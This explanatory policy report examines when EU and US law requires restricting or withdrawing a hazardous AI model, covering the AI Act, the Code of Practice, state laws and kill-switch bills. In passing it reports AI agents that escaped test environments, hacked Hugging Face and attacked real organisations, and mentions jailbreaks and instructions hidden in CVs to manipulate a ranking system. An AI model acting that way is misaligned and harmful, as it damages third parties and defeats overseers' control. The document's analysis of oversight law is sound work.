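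Much of this testing depends on the developer's consent. In May 2026, Microsoft announced agreements with CAISI and AISI to test its most advanced models and their safeguards (*Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, 2026). Such agreements give evaluators access they could not otherwise get. But evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism, and developers have a reason to choose evaluators who do.

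Repeating a test is the best check on a biased or careless tester, but it is often impossible. Anyone can run ExploitBench, which is public, but Epoch AI's index also includes results from OpenAI's private tests and from XBOW, a security company whose methods Epoch AI could not confirm in detail. Publishing every test would let others repeat it, but the questions would leak into training data. A reasonable compromise is for a second trusted body to hold the private questions and rerun the test.

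Experts generally favour outside testing. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues surveyed 76 experts about four kinds of risk for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). Depending on the risk, 62% to 87% agreed that independent audits before release would reduce it. Only about 8% of the experts worked in industry, so the survey is weak evidence of what developers think.

Independent researchers have less protection than invited ones. According to a 2025 policy brief from Stanford University's HAI institute, AI companies often block safety research through their terms of service or suspend researchers who report flaws. The brief calls for a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish people who test in good faith. The researcher in the example may have broken the assistant's terms of use by checking whether it was dangerous, and might decide it is safest to tell nobody.

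In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that helps organisations receive reports of security flaws, introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research. Organisations that adopt it agree not to sue good-faith testers, to exempt them from some restrictive terms, and to support them if someone else brings a claim over the authorised research. HackerOne cites recommendations including *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues on how outsiders should report flaws in general-purpose AI. The safe harbor is voluntary, so it doesn't protect people who test the products of companies that haven't adopted it.

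Protection for testers needs limits because a test can do damage. In 2026, AISI, a government institute, was running a routine evaluation of hacking ability when the AI agents it was testing took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A researcher working alone can lose control of a test too.

A useful report would let the developer repeat the test. It would include the model's name and version, the date, the exact requests and answers, the number of attempts and how many succeeded, and whether the safeguards were on. It would also record whether the researcher tried the same requests on other models, since that comparison is the quickest evidence of marginal risk. The report should go to the developer in private, because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers before anyone could repair the safeguard.

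### What is one positive test worth?

A company or regulator has to act on evidence that may be wrong. The following example uses invented numbers to show how the strength of a test relates to the drawbacks of a response.

Suppose that 5% of models like the one in the office assistant are hazardous, meaning that all four statements in the table at the start of this section are true of them. A test flags 80% of hazardous models and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Out of 2,000 models, 100 are hazardous, and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 190 of the other 1,900. A flagged model therefore has about a 30% chance of being hazardous (80 out of 270).

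Suppose a second team runs an equally accurate, independent test on the 270 flagged models. It flags 64 of the hazardous ones and 19 of the harmless ones, so a model flagged twice has a 64 in 83 chance of being hazardous, or about 77%. If the second test clears a model, its chance of being hazardous is about 9%.

As with the faulty heater, a measure is worth taking when the probability of a hazard is greater than the measure's cost divided by the harm it would avert (C/H). If either measure would avert 40 units of harm, a full withdrawal that costs 10 units is worth taking when the probability is above 25%, and a brief restriction that costs 2 units is worth taking when it is above 5%.

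| Evidence | Chance that the model is hazardous | Brief restriction (needs more than 5%) | Full withdrawal (needs more than 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 5% | Borderline | No |
| One positive test | 30% | Yes | Yes, narrowly |
| One positive, then one negative | 9% | Yes | No |
| Two positive tests | 77% | Yes | Yes |

One positive test only narrowly justifies withdrawal, and a slightly higher false alarm rate would reverse that conclusion. If the test wrongly flagged 15% of harmless models instead of 10%, the probability that a flagged model is hazardous would be about 22%, which is too low to make withdrawal worthwhile. Nobody knows the false alarm rate of a real AI evaluation precisely enough to distinguish 10% from 15%.

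The calculation also assumes the two tests are independent. Two teams that use the same public benchmark will both be affected by its leaked questions and loopholes. If the second test repeated the errors of the first, the probability would stay at 30% however many teams ran it. A second tester should therefore use different tasks and methods where possible.

The calculation also makes the simplifying assumption that each measure averts all the harm. If that were true, nobody would choose withdrawal, since the restriction would achieve the same result for a fifth of the cost. If the restriction instead averts only half the harm, or 20 units, it is worthwhile when the probability is above 10%. Moving from restriction to full withdrawal costs another 8 units and averts the other 20, so that step is worthwhile only when the probability is above 40%. The company would therefore restrict the model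 after one positive test and withdraw it after two.

Marginal risk can change whether withdrawing a model is worthwhile. If attackers could cause three quarters of the harm with another model, withdrawing this one would avert only 10 units of harm, no more than the 10 units lost by doing so. Withdrawal would not be worthwhile even if the company were certain that the model was hazardous.

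## What does European Union law require?

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to request that they restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act does not expressly require a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model after an alarming test. Its express duty to withdraw or recall covers only "high-risk" AI systems and will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

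One part regulates high-risk AI systems and the other regulates general-purpose models. A model is the trained component of an AI system, which is the finished product people use, such as the office assistant. The rules on high-risk systems closely resemble product safety law, and national authorities will enforce most of them. The rules on general-purpose models mainly bind developers, and the AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces them.

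### High-risk systems

A system is high-risk if its maker intends it for one of the purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as ranking job applicants or assessing people's credit. AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts, is also high-risk. An assistant that drafts emails and summarises documents would not normally be high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 20* gives the current text of the provider's duties. The provider is the company that markets the system under its own name. Other articles cover the rest of the supply chain.

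| Role | Trigger | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Provider (Article 20) | It has reason to consider that its system breaks the Act. | Immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and tell the other companies in the chain. |
| Importer (Article 23) | It has sufficient reason to consider that a system it is about to sell breaks the Act. | Hold the system back until someone fixes it. If the system presents a risk, tell the provider and the authorities. |
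| Distributor (Article 24) | It has reason to consider that a system it has already supplied breaks the requirements. | Correct, withdraw or recall the system, or ensure that another company does. If the system presents a risk, immediately tell the provider or importer and the authorities. |
| Deployer in the EU sense (Article 26(5)) | It has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk. | Suspend use, and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. |

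The provider's duty to withdraw or recall depends on a breach of the Act, so danger alone does not trigger it. If the provider becomes aware of a "risk", which Article 79(1) defines as an unacceptable risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also investigate the causes immediately and inform the authorities.

Under Article 79 of the AI Act, a national authority that has sufficient reason to think an AI system presents a risk must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company fails to do so, the authority can itself ban or recall the system. Under Article 82, the authority can also demand measures to remove the risk from a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

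Companies do not yet have to follow the high-risk rules, because the EU postponed them in July 2026 by amending the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These are 16 months and one year later than the original dates.

Many governments were not ready to enforce the rules. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would act as their single point of contact, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

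### General-purpose models: from an incident to a recall

The strictest rules on general-purpose models apply only to those with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could have a significant impact across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on safety assumed that the rules would bind only about 5 to 15 companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the code.

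Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". An alarming test result is not an incident, because nobody has yet come to harm. The developer may have to reassess the model and improve its safeguards in response, but Article 55 does not require it to report the test separately to the authorities.

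The AI Office can learn about the test from other people. Article 89 lets "downstream providers", who include app makers, complain that a developer has broken the Act. A complaint must set out the facts, the provisions concerned and why the provider thinks the developer broke them. Article 89 does not give independent researchers this right. But the AI Office has also opened a general complaint tool and a whistleblower channel, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

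Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists may also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. This threshold is low, since a suspicion is enough if the panel can give reasons for it. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but it doesn't have to.

The Commission usually begins by asking for information. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets it demand the developer's documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance. Each request must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer that had received the researcher's letter would therefore risk a fine if it omitted the letter when asked about known jailbreaks.

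The AI Office can test the model if the answers are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. Under *Article 92*, it must first consult a board of representatives from the member states, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing. The Commission can request access through the interface that customers use or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which could give its experts much deeper access than most outside evaluators get.

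### What evidence does a withdrawal need?

The power to have a model withdrawn is in the European Commission's *Article 93*. The article lets the Commission request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- Under point (a), the developer must comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU.
- Under point (b), the developer must mitigate a risk if the AI Office has evaluated the model and the results raise a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the EU.
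- Under point (c), the developer must "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

The phrase "serious and substantiated concern" appears only in point (b), so on a literal reading it applies to mitigation and not to withdrawal. To justify a withdrawal, the Commission needs to show only that the measure is necessary and appropriate, and it does not have to have tested the model. On that reading, the Act sets a higher evidential threshold for mitigation, such as adding a filter, than for taking the model off the market.

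A court might not accept such a literal reading. EU law requires the Commission to act proportionately, so it should not have a model withdrawn if a lesser measure would work. Without good evidence about both the hazard and the safeguards, the Commission would struggle to prove that no lesser measure would work. A developer could also argue that lawmakers can hardly have wanted to require less proof for the harsher measure. In the Commission's favour, if point (c) required a completed evaluation, it would be of little use against a developer that refused access for testing. No court has had to decide the question.

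Although the Act calls all these measures requests, Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request under Article 93, as well as for breaking the rules, giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, far more than the CPSC's maximum.

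Article 94 also gives developers the procedural rights that companies have under general EU market surveillance law, including the usual ten working days to respond. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. If the developer offers to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case, an outcome similar to a consent order with the CPSC.

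Article 93 of the Act applies the terms "withdraw" and "recall" to models, but Article 3 defines them only for AI systems. Recalling a system means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling its use. Withdrawing a system means stopping it from reaching the market while it is in the supply chain.

This makes little difference for a model on the developer's own servers. But nobody can take back downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so the Commission would have to ask for something less than a full recall, such as a public warning or an effort to have hosts remove their copies.

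### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter covers models that pose systemic risk. Most of the relevant developers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Others must comply with Article 55 in some other way, and signatories may withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

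The Code comes much closer than the Act to imposing a duty to withdraw models. Each developer must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept. For dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests may underestimate a model's abilities and users may get past its safeguards.

A developer that has signed the Code may keep a model on the market only while it judges the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or the developer can foresee that they soon will be, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", improve its safeguards and assess the risks again. The Code does not specify when the developer must withdraw or recall a model rather than restrict it. The developer sets its own risk limits and judges whether the model exceeds them, although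 it must explain both the limits and the judgment to the AI Office.

Before release, the developer gives the AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. It must update that report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the explanation. The grounds can include a near miss or a development that casts doubt on earlier tests. A credible letter from an outside researcher could qualify if it showed that safeguards the developer had relied on did not work.

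The developer must complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time" and give it to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. This deadline is looser than the CPSC's, since a developer could spend weeks studying the researcher's letter before the AI Office heard about it.

The Code sets firmer deadlines once harm has occurred. They run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough:

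- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

The developer does not have to explain the cause of the incident in its first report. It must add to that report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and then file a final report within 60 days. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of fault.

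### How the Code treats outside evaluators

Developers that sign the Code must normally test a new model for systemic risks themselves and have independent experts test it too. The experts must have no financial or managerial ties to the developer. The Code suggests that most evaluations need at least 20 business days. It also says that evaluators should have access, where appropriate, to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible.

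A developer can go ahead without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second is when the model is no more capable or dangerous than a "safe reference model" that has already gone through the process. If somebody later discovers a hazard in the reference model, the developer has six months to find another reference or carry out the full assessment, which is a long time to keep a model in service after the main argument for its safety has failed.

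Testing continues after release, when the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer promises not to retaliate against them for testing the model or publishing what they find, provided that they do not misuse personal data, endanger the public or make threats. It can delay publication by at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would increase the danger.

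The researcher who tested the office assistant probably has no such protection. The Code's promises cover evaluators who were given access by a developer, and this researcher used a product made by a company that hasn't signed the Code. The Code lists anonymous reporting channels and rewards for finding flaws only as examples of how developers might monitor their models.

The AI Office can hardly check all of this alone. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before its new powers took effect. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the Office's safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* warns that there are also few independent evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models.

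### How the AI Office has used its powers

Developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could not enforce them. Instead, it held "technical compliance dialogues", where developers explained how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and planned to continue or intensify them after 2 August 2026, using formal powers if dialogue is not enough. WSGR Data Advisor notes that developers of models that went on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

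A dialogue may get a filter repaired sooner than a formal case would. But it need not leave a public record, so an outsider who reported a hazard might never learn whether the AI Office followed up.

The new powers came just after a series of accidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already in talks with both companies by 31 July.

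The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). One set of questions covered safety and security, and the other covered copyright and transparency. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that most of the companies were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office.

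On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for AI companies to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen observes that the Commission had not publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

By mid-October the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. It had decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report. In early December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing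 the answers, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

As of 6 December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had asked any developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it had not announced a fine for a general-purpose model.

Even the investigations of the summer's incidents may face a legal obstacle. The Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. The Commission could argue that the escapes reveal poor risk assessment, a view that Stanciuc attributes to people familiar with the matter. The Code supports that argument because it calls for developers to manage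 risks during development as well as after release.

The exemption would not help the developer in the researcher's letter, because its model is already on the market and the researcher found the problem in a product that customers use.

### A French app maker receives the letter

Suppose the office assistant comes from a company in Lyon, which rents the model from an American developer. The model poses systemic risk, and the developer has signed the Code. The researcher's letter arrives in December 2026, and nobody has reported an attack.

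**What the app maker must do now.** The AI Act does not require it to switch the assistant off or report the letter. Cornelißen points out that the Commission's threats concern developers and create no new duties for companies that build on their models. The app maker must tell users that they are dealing with an AI, but that has nothing to do with the hazard. It has several options:

- It can send the letter to the developer, which is the only company that can repair the model itself.
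- It can ask the developer for up-to-date information on the model's capabilities and limitations, which Article 53 requires developers to provide to app makers.
- It can complain to the AI Office under Article 89 if it believes that the developer has broken the Act, for example by ignoring a known risk.

A provider should also check laws outside the AI Act. General product safety rules may apply if it sells to consumers, and the new Product Liability Directive gives it a financial reason to act when evaluations reveal hazardous capabilities.

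**What it must do once the high-risk rules apply.** Suppose the company launches a feature in 2028 that ranks job applicants. It would be the provider of a high-risk system, even though it did not train the model. (If it had launched the feature before 2 December 2027, the rules would generally apply only after a significant change to the design.) When a letter like the researcher's arrived, the company would have to do the following:

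- It would have to consider whether the letter gave it reason to think that its system broke the Act, which requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to manipulate them.
- If so, it would have to correct, disable, withdraw or recall the feature immediately and tell its customers. Moving the feature to a safer model could be enough.
- If there was a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it would also have to investigate and inform the French authorities. Employers that had reason to see such a risk in normal use would have to stop using the feature.

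The app maker's duties would depend heavily on what the researcher had found. If applicants could move themselves up the ranking by hiding instructions in their CVs, the feature would probably fail the Act's security requirements. The model's ability to attack a bank is a weaker reason to recall a recruitment tool, because the tool could rank applicants fairly and securely even if the underlying model remained a danger to banks. The high-risk rules might therefore not require the app maker to do anything about the hazard in the original letter, even in 2028.

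In December 2026, the developer already has a duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so it must check the researcher's finding. If the finding undermines the developer's case for the model's safety, it must update its report to the AI Office. If it can no longer call the risk acceptable, the Code requires it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. If a criminal then used the model in a serious cyberattack, the developer would have five days after learning of the model's involvement to report it, or two days if the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

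Article 93 does not require anyone to warn app makers before a withdrawal. The company in Lyon could first learn of the withdrawal when its assistant stopped working.

### When an app maker becomes the model's provider

An app maker that changes a model enough can take on the developer's duties. Under an indicative threshold in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the app maker becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the app maker can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations.

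If the original model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, for example, the app maker would cross the threshold at 2 × 10^25. A company that fine-tuned the model on its own documents with 10^21 operations would use one twenty-thousandth of the threshold amount. Few app makers will come close. An app maker that crossed the threshold would itself have to comply with Article 55 if the original model had systemic risk.

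This threshold measures the size of a change, not its danger. A small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, so an app maker could make a model much more hazardous without becoming its provider. The original developer remains partly responsible, because the Code requires safeguards that can withstand such tampering.

The rules for high-risk systems use a different test, which does not depend on computing power. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that set up the plain office assistant to rank job applicants could become a provider in the last of these ways without altering the model.

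## What do the United States and other countries require?

No American law on AI expressly requires a company to withdraw a general-purpose model after an evaluation reveals a hazardous capability. California makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would let the federal government shut a model down, but none is law.

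### State laws

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours.

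SB 53 has no clause on withdrawal, but a large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million for failing to follow the "frontier AI framework" that it must publish on catastrophic risks. A developer could therefore break the law by keeping a model running after its safeguards fail if it has promised to suspend the model in that case, but not if it has promised only to look into the problem.

The researcher's letter may not describe a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The law's definition covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A model that writes attack code for a human hacker does not clearly fit either description.

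New York's RAISE Act covers developers of a similar size and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 went much further and would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Deployment included making a model available to others, so a developer that discovered such a risk after release would arguably have had to stop supplying the model.

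Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a similar ban. The bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required developers to be able to shut their models down. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, includes neither provision.

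Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit might reveal that a developer had ignored a letter like the researcher's, but possibly not until months later.

All three laws apply to developers, so they do not require the software company or a host to act on the letter. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, but the researcher's finding is not such an incident.

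### Bills in Congress

House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that none had reached the full House. The table compares the main proposals on hazardous models and omits the AI LEAD Act, which deals with compensation. Dashes mark details missing from press coverage of a bill.

| Bill (none is law) | Trigger | Evidence required | Official and measure | Appeal | Penalty | Hosts and app makers |
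|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | That such an incident has occurred | The Secretary of Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown | – | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | Aimed at developers; a federal agency would decide which companies it covers |
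| AI Incident Reporting Act | A dangerous capability, security breach or safety incident | Thresholds that the Commerce Department would set | The developer reports to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days | – | – | Aimed at developers |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (H.R. 9925) | An imminent catastrophic risk | A preliminary determination at first, then a written finding | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model | A hearing, then a federal court | Up to $10 million a day, and prison for wilful violations | Bound if they know of an order and act together with the developer |
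| FRONTIER Act, revised | A dangerous model | Assessments by independent verifiers | A new regulator in the Commerce Department; the government can block a model | – | – | – |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | A breach of federal safety standards, or a serious and immediate danger | Tests by government evaluators | The Secretary of Commerce can block a release or halt a model | "Due process", according to its sponsors | Civil penalties | – |
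| MONITOR Act | The planned release of an advanced model | Assessments by independent verifiers | A new regulator in the Commerce Department must approve the release | – | – | – |

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the first of these bills, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. The bill would require the largest developers to maintain the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. A developer without that ability could pay up to $2 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the Secretary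 of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before ordering a shutdown.

According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the government could issue such an order only after a loss of control or serious harm. A hazardous capability alone would therefore not be enough. The researcher's letter describes neither a loss of control nor serious harm.

The bill reportedly exempts red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Without an exemption, a developer might avoid difficult tests for fear that a bad result would bring a shutdown order. But OpenAI's models escaped during such a test, an internal evaluation of their hacking ability. If the exemption covered everything that happens in a test, the bill could fail to cover the accident that lawmakers cited in support of it. The exemption would work better if it ended once a model reached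 systems outside the test.

Moran's own AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, is closer to the reporting duty in American product safety law. Developers would have to report dangerous capabilities as well as incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Commerce Department would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents. Developers would have seven days to report, longer than the CPSC's 24 hours, but they might have to report the researcher's finding before anyone was hurt. That would depend on the reporting thresholds, which the department would set after consulting developers and other experts.

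### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. As introduced, the bill would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if any of these presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage or loss, in a single incident. Unlike SB 53, the bill covers help developing a "cyber weapon" if that help is not publicly available. The researcher's finding could therefore qualify, but only if there is evidence that an attack on the bank might cause damage on that scale.

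The word "imminent" may narrow the bill less than it seems to, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present before any disaster is near, so a capability that nobody has yet misused could meet that definition. A developer would reply that Congress must have meant "imminent" to exclude dangers that are still remote.

The definition of catastrophic risk also partly accounts for marginal risk. It excludes information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer could point to a textbook with the same information, but not to a rival's chatbot.

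The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination and no technical assessment, so the government could issue one before repeating an outsider's test. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order was issued. The Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too urgent, but would have to explain why in writing.

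If the bill were law, a developer that received a provisional order on 1 March would have to stop at once and would have until 11 March to request an expedited hearing. If it requested one on 11 March, the Secretary would have to hold the hearing and decide by 10 April. The provisional order would lapse on 15 April, after 45 days, unless the Secretary had replaced it with a final order.

At the hearing, the government would have to give the developer all the information it had relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define "adequate", so it is unclear whether the government would have to show that the danger was more likely than not. The Secretary who issued the order could also choose the hearing officer.

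A final order requires a written finding that explains the facts and the reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing the risk in question, the finding must also include a technical assessment that uses them. The order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time. Published methods would make decisions easier to compare, and the developer could check whether the government had followed the methods.

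The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court could overturn the order if it was unlawful or "arbitrary" but would not decide for itself how dangerous the model was. Before a final order, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A model could therefore be offline for more than a month, and if the Secretary then let the provisional order lapse, the developer might never get an ordinary court hearing.

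The CPSC, by contrast, must offer a hearing before ordering a recall. The FRONTIER Act's approach makes more sense for a danger that could spread in hours, but the developer bears most of the harm from a mistaken order. The 45- and 90-day limits reduce that harm, as does a rule against repeating a provisional order without materially different facts.

An order can be limited to particular users, purposes or means of access, or apply only while a specified safeguard is missing. If a repair could remove the danger, the order must describe the repair. The Secretary must lift the order once the risk is no longer imminent and must respond within 14 days to a request to lift it. In the researcher's case, the order could require the developer to block the code-writing requests while the assistant continued to draft emails. But the bill does not expressly require the Secretary to choose the mildest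 measure that would work.

An order would bind the developer, its affiliates, and anyone else who knew of the order and acted with them in the deployment it restricted. That would probably include a cloud service that kept running the model for the developer, and it might include an app maker that kept sending requests to the model. The order would normally also cover fine-tuned versions and later models trained in substantial part on the original's answers. A stranger running a downloaded copy would be harder to bind, because they might not be acting with the developer.

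### Who would tell the government?

The July text relies mainly on developers and licensed outsiders for warnings. A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after learning facts that make it reasonable to believe one has occurred. The definition of such an incident is broader than California's because it includes theft of model weights or loss of control even if nobody is hurt.

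Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization". The verifier would assess the developer's safety measures at least every six months. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Members of the public, including independent researchers, could report incidents confidentially, but the government would have to review reports only if they came from developers.

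The July text would have made this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would have limited the use of other powers for that purpose, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic's models in June. The text would also have barred states from newly requiring developers to disclose risks, undergo audits or report incidents. According to Trahan's office, that clause was aimed at laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. States could still have regulated companies that deploy models made by others, for example by requiring app makers to stop using a dangerous model.

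### The later drafts

In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft bill that would also give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it already was.

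*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals that existed by early December: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act draft and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. None overrides stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July text, has not formally joined it.

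The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. The other two bills rely on independent verifiers. Government evaluators would not depend on the developer for their fees, and they could see a dangerous result as soon as the company did. But the government would have to recruit enough qualified people to run the tests.

Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the bill's emergency power would apply to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The Secretary of Commerce would get this power almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

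A delay may be hard to avoid because the tests and auditing methods are not ready. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects to a proposed federal framework that also relies on severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, because these depend on methods "that do not yet exist". If an emergency power starts before the methods are ready, the Secretary would have to decide early cases on less reliable evidence.

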